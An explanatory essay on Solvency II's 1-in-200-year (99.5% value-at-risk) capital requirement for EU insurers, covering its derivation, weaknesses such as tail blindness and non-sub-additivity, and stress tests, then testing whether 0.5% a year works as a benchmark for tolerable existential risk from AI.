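# Solvency II's 1-in-200-year capital standard as a benchmark for AI tail risk

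## What the 1-in-200 rule requires and where it came from

Solvency II, the European Union's regime for supervising insurance companies, has applied since 1 January 2016. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% probability of absorbing its losses over the next twelve months. This leaves a 0.5% chance, or one in 200, that the capital runs out within the year. The standard is also relevant to how much catastrophic risk from advanced AI a regulator might accept and whether insurance could ever cover losses on that scale, but how it applies to these questions depends on what it measures and why officials chose it.

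An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, often decades later in life insurance. Customers have little chance of judging whether it will still have the money. Their first protection is the insurer's reserve for future claims, legally called technical provisions. This is roughly the price at which another insurer would take over the policies. The insurer's own funds are its assets minus its liabilities, plus certain other items that count as capital. A company with assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €800 million has own funds of €200 million. It can lose that much through storms, lawsuits or a falling stock market before it owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

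When an insurer fails, policyholders can lose much of what they are owed. According to the European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007), British insurers that failed, mostly in the 1990s, left gross liabilities of £12.5 billion, and claimants were expected to recover an estimated 40% of that. Across the EU, insolvencies outside life insurance cost more than €500 million a year between 1999 and 2003. A later Commission study, hosted by EU Monitor, found that many member states had no guarantee scheme to compensate insurance policyholders, or had one that covered only some types of policy.

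### The definition in the law

The legal basis is Article 101 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), which sets the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) equal to the value-at-risk (VaR) of an insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Basic own funds exclude money that the insurer could call in but has not yet received, such as guarantees. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, reproduces the article in its online rulebook, on the page *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*.

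VaR is a quantile, a cut-off point in a probability distribution. Write OF₀ for own funds today and OF₁ for own funds in a year's time, in today's money. The loss over the year is L = OF₀ − OF₁, which is negative if the insurer makes a profit. Then:

SCR = VaR₉₉.₅(L) = the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.995.

An insurer whose own funds exactly equal its SCR therefore has at most a 0.5% probability of ending the year with liabilities greater than its assets. VaR marks only the point where the worst 0.5% of outcomes begins. Expected shortfall measures the average loss beyond that point.

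Article 101 sets several limits that matter to anyone who wants to use the 1-in-200 figure elsewhere. The calculation covers "all quantifiable risks" and assumes the insurer stays in business. It includes policies the insurer expects to write over the next twelve months. For existing policies, it counts only unexpected losses, because the technical provisions already allow for expected ones. It includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk and risks arising from strategic decisions.

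The phrase "1 in 200" comes from recital 64, one of the numbered statements of reasons that open the directive. The European Union describes the SCR there as the capital needed so that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". The European Commission said this could mean that a given insurer would fail once in 200 years or that one insurer in every 200 would fail each year. A 1-in-200-year event has a 0.5% probability every year, including the year after it last happened, so the first reading does not mean that failures come 200 years apart.

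### From separate shocks to one requirement

Few insurers can estimate the whole distribution of L directly, so the directive provides a standard formula. It splits the insurer's exposure into modules for market risk, the default of counterparties such as reinsurers, and underwriting risk (claims turning out worse than the insurer priced for) in life, health and non-life business. For each module, the insurer calculates the loss from a 1-in-200 shock. For some risks, it revalues its balance sheet under a prescribed scenario, such as a fall in share prices. For others, it multiplies a measure of volume, such as premiums, by a fixed factor.

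Suppose the company above owns shares worth €250 million and carries no other market risk. In the Commission's 2006 trial of the formula the shock for shares was a 40% fall, which would cost this company 100 (all figures in € million). Suppose its underwriting shock comes to 60. Adding the two would give 160, but that assumes the terrible year for markets is always the terrible year for claims as well. The formula instead combines the modules through a correlation matrix, a table with one number for each pair of risks:

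Basic SCR = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ),

where SCRᵢ is the requirement for risk i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j. The directive's own figure for market risk against each kind of underwriting risk is 0.25, so

√(100² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 60) = √16,600 ≈ 128.8.

The full calculation also adds a charge for operational risk and adjusts for losses that lower taxes or policyholder bonuses would absorb. Without these, the SCR is 128.8, and own funds of 200 give a solvency ratio of 200 ÷ 128.8, or about 155%.

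The requirement depends heavily on the correlation. It would be 116.6 at a correlation of zero, 140 at 0.5, and the full 160 at 1. The square-root rule gives a true 99.5% quantile if the losses follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several risks), and is otherwise an approximation.

Insurers may build an internal model instead if the formula fits their business badly or they can afford something more refined. Such a model typically simulates a very large number of possible years, and the SCR is the loss exceeded in only the worst 0.5% of them, or 500 years out of 100,000. The supervisor must first approve the model, and the insurer must show that it uses the model to run the business, test it against actual results and document where it does not work. The European Commission expected this route to be expensive and conceded that it left considerable subjectivity in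 the choice of design, parameters and data. Two competent teams could therefore calculate different SCRs for the same company at the same 99.5% level.

### What happens when capital falls short

An insurer that drops below its SCR has not failed. If the company in the example lost €80 million, its own funds would be €120 million against a requirement of €128.8 million, but it would still own €120 million more than it owed. The breach brings in the supervisor while the company still has capital left. The company has two months to submit a recovery plan and six months to restore its capital or reduce its risks. The supervisor can extend the six-month deadline, and can do so for longer if markets have fallen exceptionally.

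The directive also sets a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR). It uses a simple formula aimed at an 85% confidence level over one year and limits the result to between 25% and 45% of the SCR, or between 32 and 58 for the example company. If an insurer's capital falls below the MCR, the law treats the risk to policyholders as unacceptable. The insurer has one month to present a plan for restoring the minimum within three months of the breach, and it loses its authorisation if it cannot do so.

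Setting the gap between the two thresholds took some work. Officials from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, told a House of Lords committee that in the latest round of trial calculations, the draft minimum for life insurers had sometimes been as high as the SCR and sometimes below zero (Select Committee on European Union, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). The FSA wanted a clear gap so that it could increase pressure on an insurer gradually, starting with closer scrutiny, then moving to a less risky portfolio, and finally to a halt in new business or a transfer of the policies to another firm.

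The 0.5% figure describes a company whose own funds exactly equal its SCR, so it is not a forecast of how many insurers will fail. Companies generally hold more than the SCR (French insurers as a group stood at 241% of it in June 2025), and supervisors intervene as a company's capital falls. In the worked example, if losses followed a normal distribution, own funds of 200 would imply a chance of ruin closer to one in 30,000 than one in 200. That estimate is unreliable because real losses have fatter tails. An insurer whose model understates its risks may also be far more fragile than its ratio suggests.

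### Why 99.5%

Solvency I, the regime before Solvency II, set required capital through simple fixed ratios and gave little warning when insurers were in trouble. The European Commission's *Solvency II Overview* (2015) counts 14 directives that Solvency II replaced, and criticises the old rules as insensitive to risk. An insurer could move its reserves from government bonds into shares without needing more capital. A 2005 survey by EU supervisors, cited in the impact assessment, examined insurers that had failed or nearly failed. In more than 75% of cases, the insurer had reported a solvency ratio above 100% within the year before, and in 20% the ratio had been above 200%.

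An earlier study by the supervisors traced failures and near misses between 1996 and 2001 chiefly to poor management and bad decisions about risk, rather than to low capital. This is awkward for a regime built around a capital requirement. The directive partly acknowledges the problem in recital 29, which says that some risks "may only be properly addressed through governance requirements".

Britain was already changing its capital rules. *Insurance Times* reported that under rules due to be final by the end of 2004, every insurer would assess its own capital needs and the FSA would use the result to set individual guidance. Sarah Varney of the FSA told the Select Committee on European Union that this regime aimed at the same level as the new SCR. Peter Green of the Treasury said that one British objective was to have it "rolled across Europe". The 0.5% figure entered the Commission's consultation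 papers as a "working hypothesis" in July 2005, so the dates fit a British influence on the number but do not prove it. The Commission itself cites advice from the committee of EU supervisors and a 2004 report by the international actuarial body for the choice.

Solvency II's general method, choosing a probability and a time horizon and holding capital to match, came from bank regulation, but the 1-in-200 figure did not. Green, who led the Treasury's work on insurance and bank regulation, told the Lords that protection at the banking level "equates to around a 1 in 200 probability of failure" over one year. The Commission staff's impact assessment instead puts the banking standard for credit and operational risk at 99.9%, or one in 1,000, with a separate ten-day measure for trading losses. It says the usual justification for this stricter figure, a fifth of the probability Green gave, is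 financial stability. Green may have been speaking loosely, or thinking of how the two regimes worked in practice.

The impact assessment is the best evidence of why the level was set at 99.5%. The Commission's staff assumed that no regime can prevent every failure, so the level had to be below 100%. They believed that 99.5% over a year corresponded roughly to a BBB credit rating, which Standard & Poor's gave to insurers with "good" capital. A stricter standard would mean something like an A rating, which would be better for policyholders but costlier for European insurers competing abroad. A looser standard would mean a BB rating, or "vulnerable". The staff chose 99.5% as an appropriate balance.

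They then used a 2006 trial covering 24 countries to check whether insurers could meet the new requirement. For non-life business, it was nominally 2.5 to 4.5 times the old one. Much of the increase disappeared after adjusting for changes in how insurers would value their assets and liabilities, and the industry as a whole already held enough capital, although some small non-life companies did not. The staff called these results provisional because the trial's main purpose was to test the design of the formula. The trial used only the 0.5% level, and the assessment compares the stricter and looser options in words. It does not estimate the cost of a failure to policyholders against the cost of extra capital, a calculation one would want if the figure were meant to express how much risk of ruin society should accept.

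The reasons were therefore largely conventional. One of the two aims stated in Recital 64 is to "align regulatory capital requirements with industry practices". Officials had a rating scale that investors understood, a national regime already running at that level and an industry that could mostly afford it, which are decent grounds for a capital rule. But they were setting a standard for insurers' balance sheets, and nobody involved had to ask whether 0.5% a year would be tolerable for other kinds of harm.

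The Commission also chose its risk measure for practical reasons. It called expected shortfall excellent in theory but made VaR the benchmark because most insurers and the banks already used it and it was easier to compute. Companies with internal models may use another measure if it protects policyholders equally well.

### The 2025 revision

The first thorough overhaul of Solvency II, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), keeps the 99.5% level and the one-year horizon. The directive entered into force on 28 January 2025 and applies from 30 January 2027, once member states have written it into national law (Baldauf, *Solvency II 2020 Review*, 2025). Detailed accompanying rules followed on 18 February 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision*.

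The revision lightens the duties of small and simple insurers and requires supervisors to pay more attention to risks that spread through the financial system. It also lowers the margin that insurers add to their best estimate of future claims, which is a component of technical provisions. Arthur Cox's *EU publishes amendments to Solvency II and IRRD* (2025) highlights the cut to the cost-of-capital rate that determines this margin, which falls to 4.75%. Finally, the revision makes it easier for insurers to apply a milder shock to shares they commit to holding for the long term, on the argument that a long-term owner need not sell in a crash.

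That last change can lower the capital requirement substantially without changing the confidence level. The milder shock is a 22% fall. If all €250 million of shares in the worked example qualified, market risk would drop from 100 to 55 and the SCR from 128.8 to about 91. The solvency ratio would rise from 155% to 220% with the same assets and policies. The European Union anticipated this effect and urged insurers to put any freed capital into productive investment instead of dividends and bonuses.

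Recital 31 of the new directive deals with risks that the SCR handles badly. Some, including climate change, are hard to quantify or unfold over more than the one year that the SCR covers. Insurers with material exposure to climate risk must analyse long-term scenarios in a separate assessment of their own solvency. That assessment sets no capital requirement, and the EU did not adapt the 99.5% calculation to the risks in Recital 31. Small and simple insurers are exempt from the scenario analysis.

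## What a 99.5% value-at-risk leaves out

The 99.5% calculation handles slow or poorly understood risks, such as climate change, badly. Even when an insurer can put a probability on every loss, its value-at-risk (VaR) doesn't show how large losses would be in the worst 0.5% of years. The VaR of two risks combined can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Nobody has enough relevant experience to confirm that a loss estimated at 1 in 200 has that probability.

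### Losses beyond the cut-off

Suppose an insurer sells one contract that costs it 100 with a probability of 0.4% and otherwise costs nothing. The probability of no loss is 99.6%, which is above 99.5%, so the VaR is zero. If the probability of the loss rises to 0.6%, the VaR, and with it the capital requirement, jumps to 100. The size of the loss makes no difference while its probability is below 0.5%. If the 0.4% contract cost 10,000 instead of 100, its VaR would still be zero.

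Expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 0.5% of outcomes, has neither problem. The first contract costs 100 in 0.4 percentage points of that 0.5% and nothing in the other 0.1, so its expected shortfall is (0.4 ÷ 0.5) × 100 = 80. For the contract that costs 10,000, it is 8,000.

The size of losses beyond the 1-in-200 level matters most to policyholders. Once an insurer's own funds are gone, any further loss falls on customers or a guarantee scheme rather than on shareholders. *What is a 1-in-200?* (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009), a paper by a working party of actuaries, points out that companies can have the same 1-in-200 loss but different average losses beyond it. Two insurers with the same SCR could therefore leave very different shortfalls.

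Defenders of VaR can reply that it is meant only to show whether the insurer will still be solvent in a year, which is what the regulator set out to control. Expected shortfall is also harder to model, because it averages over the part of the distribution with the least data. Many insurers could not have calculated it when *Insurance Regulation and the Global Financial Crisis* (O'Brien, 2010) reviewed British practice. They constructed a single scenario that they judged to be a 1-in-200 event and took its cost as their VaR, which gave them one point on the distribution but not the larger losses needed to calculate expected shortfall.

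The Swiss Solvency Test, in force since 2006, uses expected shortfall anyway, basing required capital on the average loss in the worst 1% of years. That average rises gradually with the chance of loss, from 40 for the 0.4% contract to 60 for the 0.6% contract.

The EU's 99.5% VaR and Switzerland's 99% expected shortfall are similar if losses follow a normal distribution. The VaR is then 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected shortfall is 2.67. The gap widens when extreme losses are more common. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard way to represent fat tails, the Swiss figure is about 20% higher than the EU one. But an insurer that wrongly assumes a normal distribution will calculate almost the same figure under either standard.

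### Combining risks

In the late 1990s, the mathematician Philippe Artzner and co-authors set out the properties that a "coherent" measure of risk should have. One is sub-additivity, which means that the risk of two portfolios together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. VaR does not always meet this condition.

If two independent contracts each have a 0.4% chance of costing 100, each has a 99.5% VaR of zero. The probability that neither produces a loss is 0.996², or about 99.2%, which is below 99.5%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. Both contracts produce a loss in only 0.0016% of cases, so the average loss in the worst 0.5% of outcomes for the pair is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.4984 × 100) ÷ 0.5, or about 100.3.

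| Measure at the 99.5% level | Each contract alone | Sum of the two | Both held together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value-at-risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 100.3 |

When the insurer spreads its risk, its capital requirement falls under expected shortfall but rises under VaR. Under a pure VaR rule, a group could cut its requirement from 100 to zero by putting each contract in a separate subsidiary, without making any policyholder safer.

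The example is an extreme case. Most insurers hold thousands of policies, and VaR is sub-additive when losses follow a joint normal distribution. Sub-additivity fails mainly for rare, all-or-nothing losses, such as cover for a single large catastrophe. The standard formula's square-root rule uses correlations of at most one, so its total can never exceed the sum of its inputs. This can hide a real risk, since the formula would combine the two zeros from the example into a total of zero, when the true VaR of the pair is 100.

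The correlations are uncertain too. O'Brien cites work by the accountancy firm Deloitte that put the correlation between market losses and customers cancelling their policies anywhere from 0 to 75%. For the company in the earlier worked example, raising the correlation between market and underwriting risk from 0 to 75% would raise the SCR from about 117 to 150. British life insurers also disagreed about whether shares and bonds move together, with assumed correlations ranging from −0.52 to 0.47 at the end of 2008.

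### Checking the level against experience

Suppose the probability of a loss larger than the SCR is 0.5% a year. The chance of going n years without one is 0.995ⁿ, which is 61% after a century and first falls below 5% at 598 years. An insurer would therefore need to go about that long without such a loss to show with 95% confidence that the annual probability was below 0.5%. The business and the world around it would also have to stay the same throughout.

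An insurer's loss experience cannot confirm that its model is accurate, but it can show within a decade that the model is far too optimistic. Two supposed 1-in-200-year losses in ten years would be good reason to distrust the model, because if it were correct, that would happen only about 0.1% of the time.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that estimating a 1-in-200-year loss is unscientific. Conditions two hundred years ago, just after the Napoleonic Wars, are little help in estimating losses from cars, modern apartment blocks or digital finance. Insurers often have only about 15 years of archived data. They fit a curve to the ordinary variation in those data and extend it to disasters they have never observed. Frezal sees no mathematical reason why the same curve should describe such extreme losses.

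Frezal's example is a stock market crash. Once shares have fallen by 50%, panic might drive them down by at least 80%. Or the authorities might stop the fall at 50% by suspending trading and pumping money into the economy. Each story implies a different distribution, and we cannot tell from a short record of normal years which is right.

Part of this argument goes too far. The rule concerns the probability of ruin over the next twelve months, so it does not require conditions to have stayed the same since 1817. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, also gives some basis for extrapolating beyond the observed data. But it assumes that the process generating the losses stays the same, and Frezal's historical point is that this process changes.

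The 2009 working party of Heath and colleagues reached a similar view of the data while still trying to make the standard work. It considered the same two readings of "1 in 200" as the European Commission. Counting years is difficult because conditions change over time, and counting companies leaves out events that hit the whole market at once. The working party preferred a third reading, a 1-in-200 chance over the coming year, because an insurer can then take account of current conditions, including whether it could still raise capital in a crisis.

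The working party also showed how unreliable estimates from the available data can be. A syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had at most 16 years of underwriting results. If the true standard deviation of its claims as a share of premiums were 50%, the working party calculated, an estimate from 16 years of data would fall between 40% and 60% only a third of the time. Adding market events from before the company's own records could double or triple the most extreme modelled losses. Managers might also tell the actuary to leave out an event like the attack on the World Trade Center because "it can never happen again". The working party concluded that such models were at least as much art as science, and warned that a more sophisticated model might only look more accurate.

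O'Brien illustrates this with a single risk, a fall in share prices. Researchers who fitted different curves to share-price data could not tell whether a 1-in-200 fall was 35% or 75%. The company in the worked example owns shares worth €250 million. With a 35% shock, its SCR would be about €118 million and its solvency ratio 170%. With a 75% shock, its SCR would be about €211 million and its ratio 95%, which would put it in breach.

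The best defence of the standard is that a common target lets supervisors compare insurers and makes each company write down assumptions that a supervisor can challenge, even if nobody can measure 0.5% accurately. British experience before Solvency II gives this some support. The FSA's individual capital guidance for life insurers averaged 114% of the insurers' own estimates. The FSA often asked for more because it did not accept an insurer's assumptions about correlation, which was one of its most common reasons.

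But the comparisons are rough. Phoenix Life, a British insurer, used a 43% fall in share prices for its own assessment, while a trial of the EU formula used 32%. Years later, as British insurers began submitting their Solvency II models for approval, actuaries at the consultancy Hymans Robertson wrote in *Imap exposes differences on one-in-200-year risks* that insurers and the regulator still had "fundamental differences" over what counted as a 1-in-200-year event.

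### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test does not require a probability. The insurer or its supervisor specifies a bad scenario, such as a 25% fall in share prices, and calculates what it would do to the insurer's finances. If an insurer holds the two contracts from the earlier example, a stress test in which both produce losses shows a loss of 200, however unlikely that scenario is.

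After the 2008 financial crisis, O'Brien wanted regulators to rely more on stress tests. He thought some failures of probabilistic models were avoidable. The American insurer AIG, for instance, had not modelled the risk that its trading partners would demand more collateral. Better practice could close other gaps, but no model would capture every event its builders had failed to anticipate. A stress test at least shows managers what kind of trouble the company could survive. Stress tests are also coherent in Artzner's sense, because the worst loss on a combined portfolio across a set of scenarios cannot exceed the sum of the worst losses on its parts.

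The weakness is that the chosen scenarios can be too mild, as O'Brien's own evidence shows. In 2004 the FSA introduced a stress test for major life insurers, intended to set enough capital to give an average, well-managed company a 99.5% probability of staying solvent for a year. The test included changes of 20% in share prices, 12.5% in property prices and 17.5% in long-term interest rates. All three fell by more than that in 2008, British shares by 32.8%, property by 26.3% and the comparable interest rate by 17.6%. The FSA then asked insurers to test a recession modelled on the 1980s, in which shares fell by 20%, less than they had just fallen in the crisis.

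O'Brien proposed that some scenarios should repeat real disasters, such as the 1974 oil crisis or the 1987 stock market crash. After a year like 2008, insurers should also apply the year's actual events to the sensitivities they had reported beforehand and compare the predicted losses with the real ones.

Reverse stress tests start from failure and work back to its possible causes. The company in the worked example has own funds of €200 million and holds €250 million of shares, so an 80% fall in share prices would use up its own funds. So would a 40% fall combined with €100 million of unexpected claims. Managers can then consider what might cause either scenario. The tests also cover causes of failure that a balance sheet might not show, such as a market change that makes the company's business model unworkable. The Bank of England expects insurers to run reverse stress tests as part of their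 own assessments of risk and solvency.

### Recent results

EIOPA's latest stress test of European insurers, in 2024, used a scenario in which worsening geopolitical tensions disrupted supply chains, slowed growth and revived inflation. Reinsurance News reported that the 48 participating insurers, from 20 member states, held about 75% of the market's assets. In the scenario, government bond yields rose, share and property prices fell sharply, and customers surrendered policies in large numbers, according to the Dutch central bank, DNB. CIR Magazine's *Geopolitical risks just about manageable for EU insurers* described this combination of shocks as more severe than the level to which the EU had calibrated the capital requirement.

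EIOPA (2024) reported that the insurers' aggregate solvency ratio fell from 221.8% to 123.3%, with a capital loss of more than €270 billion. The ratio recovered to 139.9% once EIOPA allowed the insurers to respond, for example by changing their investments. It stayed above 100% largely because they had started with more than twice the required capital, a cushion that a group starting at exactly 100% would not have had.

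In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a three-week live test in which general insurers had to respond to unfolding events as they would in a crisis. The PRA published the results on 23 November. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that 25 insurers took part, including the Lloyd's market, covering more than 80% of the sector. The scenarios were a financial market downturn, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a major British windstorm. The market downturn did the most damage, cutting the aggregate solvency ratio from 183% to 158%. No insurer fell below its SCR.

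The PRA ran the exercise mainly to test crisis management, and some of its findings on that were less reassuring than the ratios. Reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy from other insurers, absorbed about 72% of gross losses from the insured events. Some companies shared this cover with other businesses in their group, so it was unclear how much would remain if several of them needed it at once. Before any corrective action, the combined events would have pushed most participants past their internal risk limits. Estimates of the ransomware losses varied widely because insurers had little data and relied heavily on judgement.

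Life insurers saw a similar fall in the PRA's 2025 test. The Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* gives an aggregate ratio of 185% before a severe financial shock and 154% after it. The PRA does not use the test to set capital requirements.

None of the reported scenarios in these three exercises includes an AI failure. The Bank of England is considering AI-related turmoil for its next system-wide exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI companies' valuations. Officials also worry that AI trading agents could react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. These scenarios concern financial losses and don't show whether insurers could price an AI catastrophe.

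### Failures on record

Sixty insurers observed for ten years supply 600 company-years, so records of actual failures might offer a way around the 598-year problem, but the evidence for Europe is patchy. *Solvency and systemic risk of European life insurers* (Chatterjee and Humphry, 2026) cites one study of failures in France, Japan, Britain and the United States between 1986 and 2006, and another covering the United States, Canada and France from 2008 to 2021. The first traced life insurers' failures largely to defaults on bonds, and other insurers' failures to low profits or inefficiency. The second linked failure to high debt. Neither gives an annual failure rate for Europe as a whole to compare with 0.5%.

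Even a good count of failures would not test the standard directly. Early intervention and extra capital could keep the failure rate well below 0.5% even if the 99.5% estimates were too low. The median European life insurer, for example, had a solvency ratio of 230% at the end of 2024 (EIOPA, 2025).

Insurers' failures are not independent either, so 600 company-years contain much less information than 600 independent observations would. Chatterjee and Humphry use a model in which each insurer's assets depend partly on a factor common to all insurers and partly on factors specific to that insurer. Suppose 1,000 insurers each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, and the correlation between their asset values is 0.2. An average of five would fail each year, but the model implies about two failures in a typical year and 56 in a year when the common factor is at its 1-in-200 worst. Someone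 who observed only typical years would therefore underestimate the insurers' risk of failure.

The SCR covers the risk to each insurer separately, so it does not limit how many could fail together. Chatterjee and Humphry estimated how much capital six large European life insurers would be short of if the whole sector were in distress. The shortfall peaked in the 2008–09 financial crisis, the eurozone debt crisis and the first months of the COVID pandemic. It has generally declined since mid-2023, but they argue that capital requirements should take this shared risk into account.

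## Does 0.5% a year set a standard for tolerable AI risk?

The EU wrote its 99.5% standard for insurers' balance sheets, but some actuaries have used it to judge risks to the whole world. Their most developed argument is about climate change. There appears to be no equivalent in writing on AI risk, so the AI version below is a reconstruction.

### The climate precedent

Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, asked whether the world runs a bigger risk with its climate than insurers run with their solvency. They defined climate ruin as warming of 4°C above pre-industrial levels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, rated three of its five broad reasons for concern high at 2°C and all five high at 4°C. The choice of 4°C is open to dispute, because leading economic models at the time put the damage from that much warming at only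 1–5% of world output. Bettis and colleagues gave these models little weight because no data constrain their assumptions about such high temperatures.

Bettis and colleagues also extended the time horizon from one year to 100. A one-year test makes sense for an insurer, which can raise premiums or find more capital the next year, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A 0.5% risk repeated every year for a century comes to about 40%. They added a stricter comparison based on the AA credit rating that large reinsurers usually aim for. Companies with that rating default at about 0.02% a year, or 2% over a century.

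For the climate side, they took the chance of reaching 4°C from an earlier set of climate model runs:

| Total carbon emitted since pre-industrial times | Chance of 4°C warming |
|---|---:|
| 500 billion tonnes (roughly the total by 2016) | 0–27% |
| 1,000 billion tonnes | 0–41% |
| 2,000 billion tonnes | 18–69% |

They concluded that the world was running a larger risk than insurers are "prepared or allowed to run". Their numbers support the claim about what insurers are prepared to run much better than the claim about what the law allows. Most of each range is far above the 2% risk that AA-rated companies run. But 27% is below the 40% that the legal minimum permits, and the risk from emitting 1,000 billion tonnes exceeds 40% only at the very top of its range.

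Bettis and colleagues also saw that society might have reasons to accept more risk than an insurer does. Cutting climate risk may cost more than holding capital. Also, nobody manages the world as a board manages a company. The risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis may have been unacceptable for humanity, but the leaders involved were not deciding on humanity's behalf.

Bettis later worked on *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. It warns of "planetary insolvency", meaning severe disruption of society caused by climate change and the loss of nature. It criticises widely used carbon budgets for giving only a 50/50 chance of keeping warming well below 2°C, odds that few policymakers realise they have accepted. It recommends formal risk limits and independent risk assessments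 every year, perhaps delivered to the UN Security Council. Its key findings leave those limits to be worked out and do not adopt 0.5%. The main thing carried over from insurance is the method of starting from the worst case, deciding how much risk of it is acceptable and checking every year.

### The argument applied to AI

In *AI : X-Risk*, a talk for the same institute, the actuaries Byrne and Davis (2024) discussed extinction from AI alongside climate change, nuclear war, asteroids and disease. They reported several surveys of the odds but did not mention the 1-in-200 rule. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses other benchmarks, pointing out that hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

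An argument from the insurance rule would go roughly like this:

1. EU law accepts at most a 0.5% chance a year that an insurer holding exactly the required capital becomes insolvent.
2. An existential catastrophe caused by AI would be far worse than the insolvency of one insurer.
3. The worse the harm, the lower the probability of it that a regulator should accept.
4. So a regulator should accept much less than 0.5% a year for an AI catastrophe.
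5. Some well-informed people put the risk above 0.5% a year.
6. So if they are right, AI development is already too dangerous to permit.

Almost nobody would dispute step 2. Step 3 is plausible but doesn't say how much lower the limit should be. A regulator could set the limit by allowing the same expected loss as for an insurer. The insurer in the earlier worked example has liabilities of €800 million. If its customers lost 60% of that when it failed, as British recoveries suggest they might, a 0.5% annual chance of failure would mean an expected loss of €2.4 million a year. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at €1 million, the matching limit for extinction would be about one in 3 billion a year. Probably no developer could prove that it met such a limit, and the calculation ignores the technology's benefits.

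### Yearly risk and long-run risk

Step 5 depends heavily on the period an estimate covers. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly probability p gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years, so 0.5% a year becomes 4.9% over a decade and 39% over a century. A probability P over n years converts back to 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) a year. A 10% risk over 75 years is therefore 0.14% a year and would pass the insurance test, while a 5% risk over five years is 1.0% a year and would fail.

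Few public estimates specify a time horizon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, once suggested 10% within 20 years, as quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, opens with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six over the coming century, which covers every cause, not just AI.

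Freitas Groff (2023) tried to avoid relying on intuition by averaging over reference classes, groups of past cases that might resemble the arrival of AI more capable than humans. Different ways of combining these classes put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between 0.01% and about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

| Estimate | Probability and period | Per year, if constant | Against 0.5% |
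|---|---|---:|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% in 10 years | over 1.05% | fails |
| Hinton | 10% in 20 years | 0.53% | just fails |
| Reference classes, highest | 1 in 6 by 2070 | 0.39% | passes |
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18% | passes |
| Reference classes, highest average | 4% by 2070 | 0.09% | passes |

Estimates that don't specify a period can't be tested against an annual standard. Byrne and Davis cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 10%, and mean 19%, for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, but their slide gives no period. A 10% risk meets the insurance standard if it is spread over about 21 years or more, and a 20% risk if it is spread over about 45. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". His estimate also has no period,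 and that outcome need not mean extinction.

The assumption of constant risk is doubtful too. If a 10% risk over 75 years all fell in the five years after someone built superintelligence, it would be 2.1% in each of those years. That is about four times the 0.5% standard, even though the average over the 75 years would meet it. Byrne and Davis also report forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that vary widely with timing. The forecast chance of existential catastrophe was 60% if AI with general human-level ability arrived between 2025 and 2029, and 6% if it arrived between 2060 and 2099.

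The AI risk estimates are also unreliable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no reference class. Freitas Groff's results partly support this, since his highest figure is more than 1,600 times his lowest. Axios adds that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. If so, converting it to 1.05% a year makes it look far more exact than it is. But this uncertainty doesn't support a claim that the risk is below 0.5%. Under Solvency II, the insurer has to show that its capital is sufficient, and poor data don't justify holding less.

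Even with perfect estimates, the test would be extremely lax. When an insurer fails, existing and new insurers can take its place, but nothing could replace humanity. A society that accepted a 0.5% chance of extinction every year would have a 39% chance of being gone within a century. Ord's estimate of one in six, which he meant to be alarming, passes the test easily. Every estimate in the table would fail if the limit were 0.02% a year, the default rate of an AA-rated company.

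An AI standard would also have to specify whether the 0.5% limits each developer's risk or the combined risk from all developers. The capital rule applies to each insurer separately. If ten AI developers each ran an independent 0.5% annual risk of causing an existential catastrophe, the combined risk would be 4.9% a year. Keeping the combined risk to 0.5% would require limiting each developer to about 0.05%.

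A threshold of 0.5% a year can serve only as a loose upper bound on tolerable AI risk. A risk estimated to be above that is too high even by a lenient standard, but a lower estimate doesn't show that the risk is tolerable.

### What a capital requirement permits

Step 1 of the argument reads too much into the rule by treating it as a statement of how much harm the EU will tolerate. The SCR sets the size of an insurer's financial buffer. Extra capital makes a hurricane less likely to bankrupt the insurer, but doesn't make the hurricane itself less likely. No buffer could absorb human extinction, so an AI developer could meet a 0.5% limit only by making the catastrophe less likely.

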